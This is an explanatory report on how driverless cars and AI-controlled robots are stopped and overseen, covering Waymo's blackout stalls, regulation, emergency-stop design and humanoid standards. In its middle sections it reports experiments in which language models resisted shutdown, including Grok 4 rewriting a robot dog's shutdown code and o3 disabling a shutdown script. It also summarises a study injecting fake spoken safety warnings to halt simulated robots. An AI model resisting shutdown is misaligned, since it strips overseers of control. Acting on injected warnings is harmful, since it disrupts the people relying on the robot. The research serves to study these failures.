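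Waymo reported 1,593 stops in its filing, counting each time a car stood for two minutes or more and could not proceed without outside help. Only 829 robotaxis were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once, and SFCTA is wrong to write that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the rest, at least 63 cases by the city's count. Waymo adds that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so 1,593 may overstate the number for which it was responsible.

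The company was slow to release these numbers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that on 9 January Waymo refused to give them to the commission, calling them trade secrets. It disclosed them three weeks later. In March it still would not tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had per remote operator, although it had published worldwide totals of cars and operators two weeks earlier.

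Waymo's staff now get an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. Waymo has also given its emergency hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by urgency. It would not tell the city when it would have more capacity to respond.

### A queue with seventy servers

Simple arithmetic shows how a system that works well on most days can fail within an hour. The figures here are illustrative because Waymo doesn't publish its request rate or the average time an assistant spends on each request.

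Suppose 70 assistants each take one minute per request, so together they can handle 70 a minute. If 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, they send an average of 50 requests a minute. If the cars run into trouble independently, that number typically varies by about seven from one minute to the next, so it rarely exceeds 70 and hardly any cars wait.

Now suppose a blackout produces 100 requests a minute for half an hour. The assistants keep working at full speed, but the backlog grows by 30 every minute:

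backlog = (100 − 70) × 30 = 900 requests

wait for the last car = 900 ÷ 70 ≈ 13 minutes

The wait grows as the overload continues. A car that joined the queue after ten minutes would wait about four minutes, and one that joined after an hour would wait about 26. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended it as soon as the cars had trouble. He called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

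The real surge was probably smaller than in this example, or fewer than 70 people were free to deal with it. A backlog of 900 would be more than one request for every Waymo in the area.

In another way, the example is too optimistic, because it assumes that waiting cars cause no new requests. Smith, a legal scholar, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, and each blocked car may then request help too. If assistants answer requests in order of arrival, a car blocking five others can be left at the back of the queue while they deal with cars that can't move anyway. Smith suspected poor handling of the queue from the start, but he also considered whether the mobile network had failed or the cars had rejected the assistants' advice. Waymo's account supports the queue explanation.

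In the example, Waymo could avoid the backlog by having 100 assistants, answering requests in 42 seconds, or cutting requests by 30 per cent. Marking a blackout region reduces requests and costs much less than paying 30 extra people to wait for a rare emergency. But it only helps with a problem Waymo has foreseen. An earthquake might leave cars facing rubble, crowds and closed bridges at once, and their requests would be harder to answer than a question about a dark traffic light.

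Staffing for an average day assumes the cars won't all need help at once. That assumption is weak for a fleet running the same software in the same city, because one event can confuse hundreds of cars in the same way.

### When stopping is the problem

A driverless car is in some ways easier to oversee than a software agent in a data centre, which can do damage for months before anyone reads its logs. Everyone on the street can see a taxi stranded in an intersection. Passengers can open the door and leave, and a tow truck can remove the car whatever its software is doing.

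But a car that stops still takes up space. A coding agent that pauses for an answer costs its user some time, while a car that pauses in a traffic lane can hold up other people, including an ambulance. An emergency stop can make a robot safe in a fenced-off workspace, but it would leave a car blocking traffic.

When a driverless vehicle cannot continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for years that the definition should set a minimum standard, so that simply stopping in a live lane would not qualify. Under the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 vehicle must reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks a car that waits for advice in a live lane, when a human driver would not wait there, arguably belongs at level 3. That classification would conflict with Waymo's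 description of its cars as fully autonomous.

### What authorities can order

During the blackout, San Francisco's mayor had to rely on a phone call. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless vehicles, adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations*.

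Local emergency officials in California can now issue an electronic order that closes an area to driverless vehicles. The company has two minutes to direct any of its cars already inside to leave, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. They must give first responders instructions for removing a vehicle from the road, and since July police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks the rules, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

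The rules also address some of the gaps that Markey found. According to Automotive Fleet, they include licensing, permit and training requirements for remote staff, and a duty to report vehicles that become immobile. The DMV can restrict the size of a company's fleet or where it operates.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so the cars may take longer to leave. If such an order had arrived at 5.30 pm on the day of the blackout, Waymo could have sent the instruction in time, but a car waiting for permission to cross a dark intersection might still have been stuck there. Requiring companies to have enough staff for a citywide emergency would address this more directly. Matthew Wansley, a law professor quoted by Smart Cities Dive, has proposed with a co-author that regulators make companies rehearse emergencies in simulations, so that they discover staff shortages before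 a real emergency.

Within days, Waymo's cars were also part of the gridlock around San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and Lurie asked the state for standards covering major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, a federal lawmaker proposed standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders, Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*.

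On November 17, California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban came after robotaxis drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

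Waymo needs a permit to operate in California and controls every car in its fleet. As with a hosted software agent, an order to one company can therefore change what thousands of machines do.

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

Central control also means that one fault can stop many cars. On the evening of 31 March 2026, between 80 and 100 driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped on main roads in Wuhan, according to the news site ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Several drivers hit the stationary taxis from behind. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police came, because the car's emergency button and telephone brought no effective help. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

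The ifeng article attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers. The cars' standard response was to stop where they were. Baidu had not published the exact cause by September, according to the Chinese site FintecDaily. If ifeng's explanation is correct, more assistants would not have prevented the stoppage, because the cars could not reach them.

Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day. ifeng reports that it returned in three districts in August, about four months later. The effects went beyond Wuhan and Baidu, as China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and resumed them in July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

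In June, Chinese officials finished drafting a mandatory national standard for this kind of failure. It requires a car to handle the situation safely with its own computer when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. This should make mass stoppages less likely, but a car may also keep driving while nobody can reach it. That car would not receive an order to leave an emergency area, like those California now allows, until the connection returned or it encountered a police officer in the road.

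## An off switch on a robot dog

Baidu's taxis stopped in Wuhan when nobody wanted them to. In February 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI agents behave, reported the opposite problem in an experiment where its robot sometimes avoided shutting down after a person had pressed the off switch.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes an experiment in which a language model controlled a four-legged robot to patrol a room. The model received pictures from the robot's camera and sent back movement commands. Pressing a red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action. In some trials, the camera showed a person pressing the button and the model acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the code that handled it. This happened in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52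 of 100 simulated trials.

Ten physical trials are too few to show whether the real robot behaved differently from the simulated one. The physical result of 3 in 10 is consistent with a true rate of about 11 to 60 per cent, and the simulated result of 52 in 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 42 to 62 per cent.

Palisade Research reported that the model interfered in 2 of 100 simulated trials when the researchers explicitly instructed it to allow shutdown. That rate is a large improvement but still poor for an off switch. If each press failed 2 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 35 presses would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51 per cent.

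The model was Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's xAI, according to PNW's *The Moment Machines Learned To Say No* (2026), an article on a religious blog. The article adds that Palisade chose Grok 4 because it had often resisted shutdown in earlier tests. The blog is a weak source, though the choice would fit Palisade's other results. If the account is right, the 52 per cent figure is a poor guide to how robots running other models would behave.

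### Resistance or confusion

Palisade had already found this behaviour in software. In a 2025 test, models solved a series of maths problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, they saw a notice that the next request would trigger a shutdown script. Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

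Chin attributes such results to instrumental convergence, the idea that some steps are useful for almost any goal. A system that is off can't finish its task, so a model that is good at removing obstacles may treat shutdown as one of them, even if it has no desire to survive. Palisade's researchers suggested that training may encourage this, because rewarding models for correct answers in maths and programming may also reward them for working around obstacles.

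Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposes a simpler cause, which is that the user had asked the model both to solve the problems and to accept shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. The researchers built their own version of Palisade's test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
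|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown notice appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs, but the researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next step triggered the shutdown. In many of the other runs, it tried to save its results or submit its answers early, so the remaining 93 per cent were not all sabotage. Palisade counted only successful interference.

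Gemini's written reasoning also supports this explanation. In the runs that still failed after the instruction to comply, Gemini wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of them, it also speculated that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. With the clearest instructions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in tests of 500 runs.

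Palisade's later journal paper, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, covered 13 models and found that some interfered with shutdown despite an explicit instruction to allow it. According to the figures in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs without such an instruction. A request to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the request added that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

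Chin reports a rate of about 90 per cent for Grok 4 under a strengthened instruction. Palisade varied both the wording and the position of the instruction, which may explain the difference. Either way, Grok 4's rate of resistance varies with the prompt.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Google DeepMind tested three models but not Grok 4, which accounts for most of the interference that continued despite Palisade's instructions. The researchers' prompts also worked better in their own test than Palisade's clarified prompts did. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate in that test is probably below 0.3 per cent, but the researchers don't claim that the same wording would work elsewhere.

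Neither study is strong evidence that models have a survival drive. Thorstad adds that Palisade's paper covered only one task, in which no serious harm was possible, and that one of the 13 models accounted for most of the problem. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the survival drive was never the main worry. The commenter was more concerned that models can work out that avoiding shutdown helps with a task. Explicit instructions may override that reasoning today, but nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. This is a reasonable concern about agents with long, open-ended jobs, which these experiments did not test.

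The robot results fit the ambiguity explanation fairly well. An order to patrol a room doesn't specify what to do when somebody presses a red button, and adding one instruction removed nearly all of the interference. But the cause makes little difference to someone standing beside the robot. People press an off switch when something has already gone wrong, and the problem may be unclear instructions.

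### A button the model cannot reach

A commenter on the PNW article asked what had happened to the main power switch. Palisade's button worked through software that the model could change. The industrial emergency stop described in robot maker ABB's *Safety manual for robot* acts through dedicated safety inputs or safety protocols, so it doesn't depend on the program that controls the arm's movement.

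A robot dog could have the same arrangement. The language model would choose where to walk, a separate controller would move the legs, and the button would cut power to the motors through a circuit the model could not alter. The button would then still work even if the model rewrote the dog's shutdown code. The circuit would also need protection from software updates, because a model that could install them might regain access that way.

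Chin finds the same recommendation in research on AI agents: shutdown should not depend on the agent concluding that it ought to stop. It comes with recommendations that designers limit the tools an agent can use without supervision and avoid tasks that an agent can finish only by preventing or delaying human oversight.

Someone far from the room could probably also have cut the robot dog off from the model controlling it. Grok 4 is much too large for a robot dog's onboard computer, so if it was the model in the test, it ran in a data centre. Cutting the connection between the data centre and the robot would have ended the model's commands, whatever it had changed on the robot. But a robot may keep following the last command it received, and a bystander usually can't cut the connection.

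An independent switch only helps if someone knows how to use it. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese factory. Urada climbed over a safety fence to repair a robotic arm and accidentally activated it, and it crushed him. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but his colleagues didn't know that and couldn't help him until someone managed to turn the machine off.

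### Three ways to stop a machine

Safety standards divide stops into three categories according to what happens to the power for the actuators, the motors and other parts that move a machine. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the definitions in NFPA 79, an American standard:

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the actuators goes off at once |
| 1 | The machine uses its power to stop under control, and then the power goes off |
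| 2 | The machine stops under control, and the power stays on |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest things working. But according to the *Glossaries* section of one robot arm's manual, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to the path, and the power goes off after one second or once the arm stands still. An arm moving at 2 metres a second that slowed evenly over one second would travel another metre, which can matter to somebody nearby.

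ABB's arms use category 0 or category 1 for emergency stops. Category 2 is better suited to ordinary pauses because it leaves the power on, so the machine can move again if its control system fails.

Cutting a robot's power is not always safe, even if the robot is bolted to the floor. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns that a robot's arm can drop on a worker if a hydraulic line loses pressure. A robot that has to balance can fall whenever its power goes off.

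### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A two-legged robot stays upright because its motors keep correcting its posture. Suppose its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor and its legs give way completely when the power goes off. If nothing slowed the fall, the time to reach the floor would be

time = √(2 × height ÷ gravity) = √(2 × 0.9 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 0.43 seconds.

A person beside the robot would barely have time to react. Stiff joints or mechanical brakes would slow the collapse, but a robot with locked legs can still topple over. A robot dog is lower and has four feet, so it usually wouldn't fall as far, though it could still tumble down a staircase.

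A category 1 stop is therefore the natural choice. The robot crouches, sits or lies down, and then the safety circuit cuts the power. But the robot needs working balance software to get down, so this stop depends on some software. Designers can reduce the risk by preventing the language model from accessing the balance program and by setting a timer that cuts the power even if the robot hasn't finished getting down. If the balance program fails, the robot may fall, but that may still be safer than leaving an uncontrolled machine switched on.

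Existing standards do not cover these robots well. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice about a new standard proposed in 2025, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them. The main standard for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, and a third standard does not apply in industrial settings.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard for legged and wheeled robots that need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so the standard might appear in mid-2028. Novanta, a supplier that is taking part, writes that the drafting group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. The German standards body DIN opened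 a project in March 2026 to adopt the standard.

*ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, an unofficial summary by Humanoid Liability, lists the standard's likely contents, though the final text may differ. They include a controlled descent when power fails, warnings by sound or light where possible, clear space around the robot in case it falls, and rules for what happens to its balance after an emergency stop. A controlled descent would also require a reserve power supply, because the motors and the balance computer would have to keep working long enough to lower the robot.

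The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or limit public access. It doesn't cover household robots, although the people around them are much less likely than factory workers to have any training.

### When anyone can stop the robot

A robot can also be too easy to stop. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested in April whether a bystander could halt a robot with a few words. They simulated a home robot and put four models in control of it. At each decision, the model received an image of the room, the task, the conversation so far and a transcript of the microphone audio. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, alerting a person or stopping.

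The researchers added short safety warnings to the transcript, including "emergency stop" and "smoke detected near battery", when nothing was wrong. They compared a prompt that treated sound as trustworthy with several defensive prompts, the most sceptical of which told the model to treat all sound as unreliable. With the five most effective phrases, the results were:

| Model | Stopped, sound trusted | Stopped, sound distrusted | Any disruption, sound distrusted |
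|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70% | 2% | 27% |
| InternVL3.5 | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84% | 10% | 98% |

The last column includes false alerts to people and pauses in which the robot only acknowledged the warning. Qwen usually replied that it had heard the warning and would ignore it, but each reply replaced a useful action. It often replied instead of acting even without a false warning, so the attack does not account for all of the 98 per cent.

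The sceptical prompt also had a serious drawback, because with it all four models responded to genuine hazard warnings less than 7 per cent of the time. The words alone don't let a model distinguish a colleague's warning from one played through a hidden loudspeaker. The camera helps it check some claims, such as a spill on the floor, but not others, such as an overheating motor.

Two different false warnings generally worked much better than the same one twice. Qwen stopped in 90 per cent of trials with two different phrases and 46 per cent with a repeated one. Steinberg and Gal think the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. That would make sense if the warnings came from separate sensors, but here a single loudspeaker could play both.

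The study tested decisions in a simulation, not on physical robots, and included only defences written into the prompt. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking who is speaking before the words reach the model, or handling safety stops in a separate system. They acknowledge that an attacker in the room could simply unplug the robot or block its path.

The threat is more serious when a cloud service transcribes speech for a whole fleet, because an intruder could insert the same warning into thousands of robots' transcripts. Stopping them all might block corridors and doorways, much as Waymo's stalled cars blocked intersections.

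Because of these failures, each kind of stop needs its own rules. A physical emergency button should work for anyone who can reach it, because the person in danger may be a visitor or a child. Someone who misuses the button affects only one robot, and other people in the room may see who pressed it. A spoken command that halts the whole machine needs some check on the speaker. A remote command, including one from the maker, needs stronger proof of authority because it could reach a whole fleet. Restarting should also require authority, so that the model can't undo a stop by itself.

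Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes withdrawing a robot's permission to act from a fault or hazard. A robot lifting a heavy box may be working perfectly when its permission ends, and freezing halfway could leave the box hanging over somebody. Gill-Lakhowal recommends approving in advance a safe way to end each action, then withdrawing permission at random moments to check that the robot follows the plan. Operators should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors.

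## Humanoid robots: who holds the remote link

On 2 December 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots. The ethics standard would require a switch to turn off a robot's emotional mode. The official summary of that standard does not mention a way to stop the robot itself or specify who may control it remotely.

The proposal is at an early stage. MIIT's notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments from 3 to 9 December on plans to write the standards. Each standard takes 18 months to develop, according to AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), an automated news summary. That would put completion in mid-2028, about when the ISO standard for balancing robots might also appear.

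### What the ethics standard would require

The state news agency's report, Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), summarises the plan. It is aimed at robots that work close to people in homes, elderly care, childcare and public services, and it would require the following:

- While switched on, a robot must keep reminding people that it is a robot.
- Each robot must have a unique code that nobody can alter.
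- Users must be able to turn off the emotional mode with one click, and the robot must not lead them into emotional dependence.
- Users must actively confirm any intimate physical contact.
- Makers must obtain informed consent for data, protect private situations automatically, encrypt biometric data and delete stored data within set times. When someone scraps a robot, its data must be destroyed for good.

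Foreign coverage, such as The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026), focused on the emotional rules. The rule on contact may be harder to write. A care robot has to touch people to lift or wash them, and someone with dementia may be unable to confirm anything. The "user" may also be a nursing home rather than the person the robot touches.

The code is meant to let investigators trace an incident to whoever is responsible (Stan, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, 2026). In August the ministry had already published a draft guide that included rules for numbering and recognising humanoids (Xinhua, *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见*, 2026). If every robot has a number, an authority could in principle keep a register. No government has one for OpenClaw agents. But in an emergency, finding the maker of a dangerous robot only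 helps if the maker can do something about it.

Three robot makers, UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, are helping to draft the ethics standard. TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025) reports that the ministry had earlier proposed a 65-member standards committee with Unitree's founder and an AgiBot co-founder as deputy chairs. Makers know best what their machines can do, but they also have an interest in how far the rules restrict their access to robots they have sold.

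Some of the other eight standards may cover stopping a robot. According to Stan, two are on electrical and mechanical safety, three are on cryptography, data recording and sensitive personal data, and the rest are on chargers, electromagnetic compatibility and "whole-machine management". An emergency stop would fit naturally in the mechanical standard, and the data recording standard could determine what investigators find after an accident.

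A different ministry, the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued ethics guidelines for robot research and development on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). The guidelines call for ways to intervene manually and transfer control, so that people can suspend, adjust or end a robot's actions. Xinhua does not specify whether those people are the owner, the maker or an official, which matters a great deal for a robot with a remote link.

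### What has to run on board

A humanoid robot's computing is divided according to how quickly each part must respond. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, give figures for the fastest parts. E Lei, who led the drafting of the part of the standards on movement, explained them in Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026).

| Task | Time allowed |
|---|---|
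| Adjusting each joint | 1 millisecond or less, as a recommendation |
| Updating the robot's sense of its own posture | 5 milliseconds (200 times a second) |
| Calculating a movement of the whole body | 20 milliseconds |

E says that a robot updating its posture fewer than 200 times a second could hardly move, or would move awkwardly.

A distant server cannot meet the tightest of these limits. In one millisecond, a signal in optical fibre can travel to a point 100 kilometres away and back, with no time left for calculation. Real connections are much slower. Waymo's cars have a delay of about 150 milliseconds each way to its American assistants, or 300 milliseconds for a question and an answer. A humanoid's joints would go through 300 adjustments in that time. If the robot had started to fall freely, its centre of mass would have dropped by

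½ × 9.8 × 0.3² ≈ 0.44 metres,

which is about half the height of a typical adult-sized robot's centre of mass. Collision avoidance is also urgent. At 0.5 metres a second, the suggested top speed near people, the robot would walk another 15 centimetres before the answer arrived, and an arm swinging at 2 metres a second would travel 60.

Planning allows for longer delays. A robot deciding whether to clear the table or load the dishwasher first can stand still for a second or two, so a model in a data centre can make that decision. But a robot can also carry a computer powerful enough to plan for itself. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, on sale since August 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory, a memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes a second and a rated peak of about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. It draws 40 to 130 watts.

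Helix, a model that the American robot maker Figure introduced in February 2025, runs on the robot's own graphics processors without a network connection. Its larger part, with 7 billion weights, interprets the camera images and the spoken instruction seven to nine times a second. Its smaller part, with 80 million weights, turns the result into movements of the upper body 200 times a second.

The memory calculation used earlier for gaming cards shows that a model of this size would fit comfortably on a Jetson Thor. At two bytes per weight, the larger part takes up 14 gigabytes and the smaller one 0.16. If each step fetches all the weights once, the bandwidth needed is

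9 × 14 + 200 × 0.16 = 158 gigabytes per second,

or 58 per cent of what the Thor is rated for. Its memory would also hold a larger general model, such as the compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash, although the robot would run it slowly. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need eleven times the Thor's memory.

Battery life is one reason to use a data centre anyway. At 130 watts, the onboard computer alone would empty a one-kilowatt-hour battery in under eight hours. Makers may also prefer remote planning because it lets them use a better model, collect training data and charge a subscription.

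### What a maker can do from a distance

Control of a humanoid robot depends only partly on where its planning model runs, because a robot that does all its computing on board can still accept new software from its maker every night.

| Arrangement | If the connection fails | What the maker can do remotely |
|---|---|---|
| Planning on a remote server | The robot keeps its balance but loses the ability to plan new tasks | Read requests, change the model, refuse service |
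| Planning on board, with a link for updates | The robot carries on working | Install new software and, if the design allows it, collect logs or order a stop |
| Planning on board, with no link | Nothing changes | Nothing |

In the first arrangement, a maker can withdraw a robot's planner as easily as Anthropic withdrew Claude from a subscriber's OpenClaw. Owners of Moxie, a small talking robot for children, faced this kind of loss in December 2024, when its maker, Embodied, ran out of money. Moxie's conversation depended on a remote language model, and Embodied told parents that the robots would stop working when its servers closed. It later released software that let technically skilled owners run a replacement server at home. A humanoid that lost its server while carrying a pan of hot water would need an onboard program to put the pan down.

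The update link gives a maker more lasting power over the robot. An update can fix a dangerous fault in every robot at once. It can also remove a feature the owner paid for or, if the emotional off switch is only a software setting, change what that switch does. Authorities can use the link too, if they can compel the maker to send an update or a stop command. A Chinese regulator can compel Unitree much more easily than a French one can.

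A robot with no remote link gives its owner privacy and independence, but nobody can correct it remotely. If the maker discovers that its robots sometimes mistake a glass door for an open doorway, someone has to visit each robot or persuade its owner to install the fix. An emergency stop that anyone within reach can use matters most on these robots, because it is the only control a stranger has.

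### Remote access as a way in

A maker's remote link can also give unauthorized people access to a robot. In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with an undisclosed remote-access service that connected automatically when the robot was online. Anyone who obtained the service's management key could find connected robots and, in many cases, use their cameras and controls. Unitree described the problem as a security flaw involving a third-party service and shut the service down.

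Locked doors and strong home passwords would not have blocked this access to the owners' robot dogs, because the connection started from inside the house. Shutting down the service protected all the owners at once, which was possible only because they all depended on it. That shared dependence also made the service's key so valuable.

Later that year, Makris and Finisterre described a separate weakness in newer Unitree machines, including two humanoids. It was in the Bluetooth function owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. An attacker had to be nearby, but one compromised robot could have attacked others within range. Removing the maker's internet link would not have prevented such attacks, so even a self-contained robot needs protection on every connection it keeps.

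Researchers have paid less attention to such weaknesses than to falls and collisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards. Physical safety and cybersecurity overlap for a robot with arms, because an intruder who controls the motors can cause the same injuries as a fault in the balance software.

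The Chinese plan's tamper-proof code would not have kept anyone out of the Go1, because it identifies the robot, not the person sending it commands. The planned cryptography standard could cover access control, for instance by making a robot check a digital signature before it accepts an update. An intruder who stole the maker's signing key could still pass that check, so the most dangerous commands might also need the owner's approval.

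### When a person is behind the cameras

Some home robots have a remote link because they can't yet do housework alone. The Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, a humanoid that costs $20,000. When Neo doesn't know how to do a chore, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset can see through its cameras and guide its body, which is much closer control than a Waymo remote assistant has.

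1X lets owners decide when an operator can control the robot remotely. The company says that an operator cannot take over without the owner's approval, that owners can mark parts of the home as off limits, and that software can blur people in the picture. 1X also uses data from homes to improve its model. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has openly argued that the robot cannot get better without customers' data.

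These measures protect the owner's privacy reasonably well, but they protect other people's less well. A visiting friend, a cleaner or a teenager who lives in the house has not approved the session. Blurring a face hides less than it seems to when the operator can see the address on an envelope and hear the conversation. Customers also can't easily check that the blurring happens before the pictures leave the house.

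The first rule in the Chinese plan, that a robot must keep reminding people it is a machine, could also mislead them when a person is watching through its cameras and moving its hands. Someone might undress in front of a machine but not in front of a stranger. The standard could require a second signal, such as a coloured light, whenever a person is connected. The published summary includes automatic protection for private situations, which might cover this, but it does not mention remote operators.

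The number of operators also limits how many robots a company can support. Waymo had one assistant on duty for every 43 cars because each request took seconds. An operator guiding a robot through folding a basket of laundry is busy until the whole basket is folded. If every robot needed one hour of guidance a day and each operator worked eight hours, 10,000 robots would need 1,250 operators a day, even with perfect scheduling. A company therefore has a strong reason to use the recordings to train a model that needs less help.

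### Robots cannot be copied

Anyone with the chips can start another copy of a software agent in seconds, but another humanoid robot needs motors, gears, a battery and a factory to build it. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, while IDC counted nearly 18,000. The gap is large for such a small industry, probably partly because the firms define humanoids differently.

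Production has since risen quickly. AiSeek reports that China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, with more than 100,000 expected for the whole year. This is the weakest of the figures, because AiSeek compiles its summaries automatically and a robot that leaves the factory may spend months in a warehouse. Still, such growth is plausible in an industry that was tiny a year earlier.

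Chinese factories made 40,000 humanoids in six months, or about 220 a day. At that rate, they would need 45 days to make 10,000, the number of agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem within a week of starting. OpenAI's chips could have run an estimated 1.6 million agents with long contexts at the end of 2025, or 16 for every humanoid that China expects to build this year.

Robots also spend part of each day out of action. If a humanoid works for two hours and then charges for one, only two-thirds of a fleet is working at any moment, so 100,000 robots do the work of about 67,000. Breakdowns reduce that further, and mechanics have to repair worn knee joints one robot at a time because a software update can't fix them.

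Computing power is a much looser limit. A rack of 72 chips can serve about 3,600 agents that each read 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write. If planning remotely for one robot took no more computing power than one of these agents, 28 racks could plan for all 100,000 humanoids. Processing camera images might raise the number of racks tenfold, but 280 racks would still be well under 1 per cent of those Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Controls on AI chips therefore do little to limit the number of robots, although they could affect how well the robots plan. A government that wanted to limit the number of robots would do better to monitor the factories.

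But the robots' software can be copied as freely as any other. A factory needs time to build 10,000 new humanoids, but someone who takes over a maker's update service gets control of the ones it has already sold. Because the number of robots is growing slowly, regulators have some time to secure the remote links before there are millions of robots in homes.

### European and American rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires most machines to have an emergency stop. Makers must also design a machine so that connecting another device to it, including remotely, does not create a hazard. The control system must allow records of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload, which would help investigators work out whether an update caused an accident.

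Where supervision is relevant for autonomous mobile machinery, the regulation also requires that a human supervisor be able to receive information from the machine remotely. The supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe state. This is less control than 1X's operators have over Neo, and less than the "control transfer" in the Chinese guidelines allows. The restriction makes sense for security, because an intruder who broke into such a limited link could do less harm than one who could move the robot's hands.

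It is less clear how this will apply to home humanoids. The regulation leaves out many electrical household appliances, which other EU laws cover, and a maker might argue that a laundry-folding robot is one of these appliances. Makers of humanoids that the regulation does cover will have to meet general requirements for about a year and a half before the ISO standard is likely to provide detailed tests for robots that can fall over. Until then, two makers could reach different conclusions about what an emergency stop should do.

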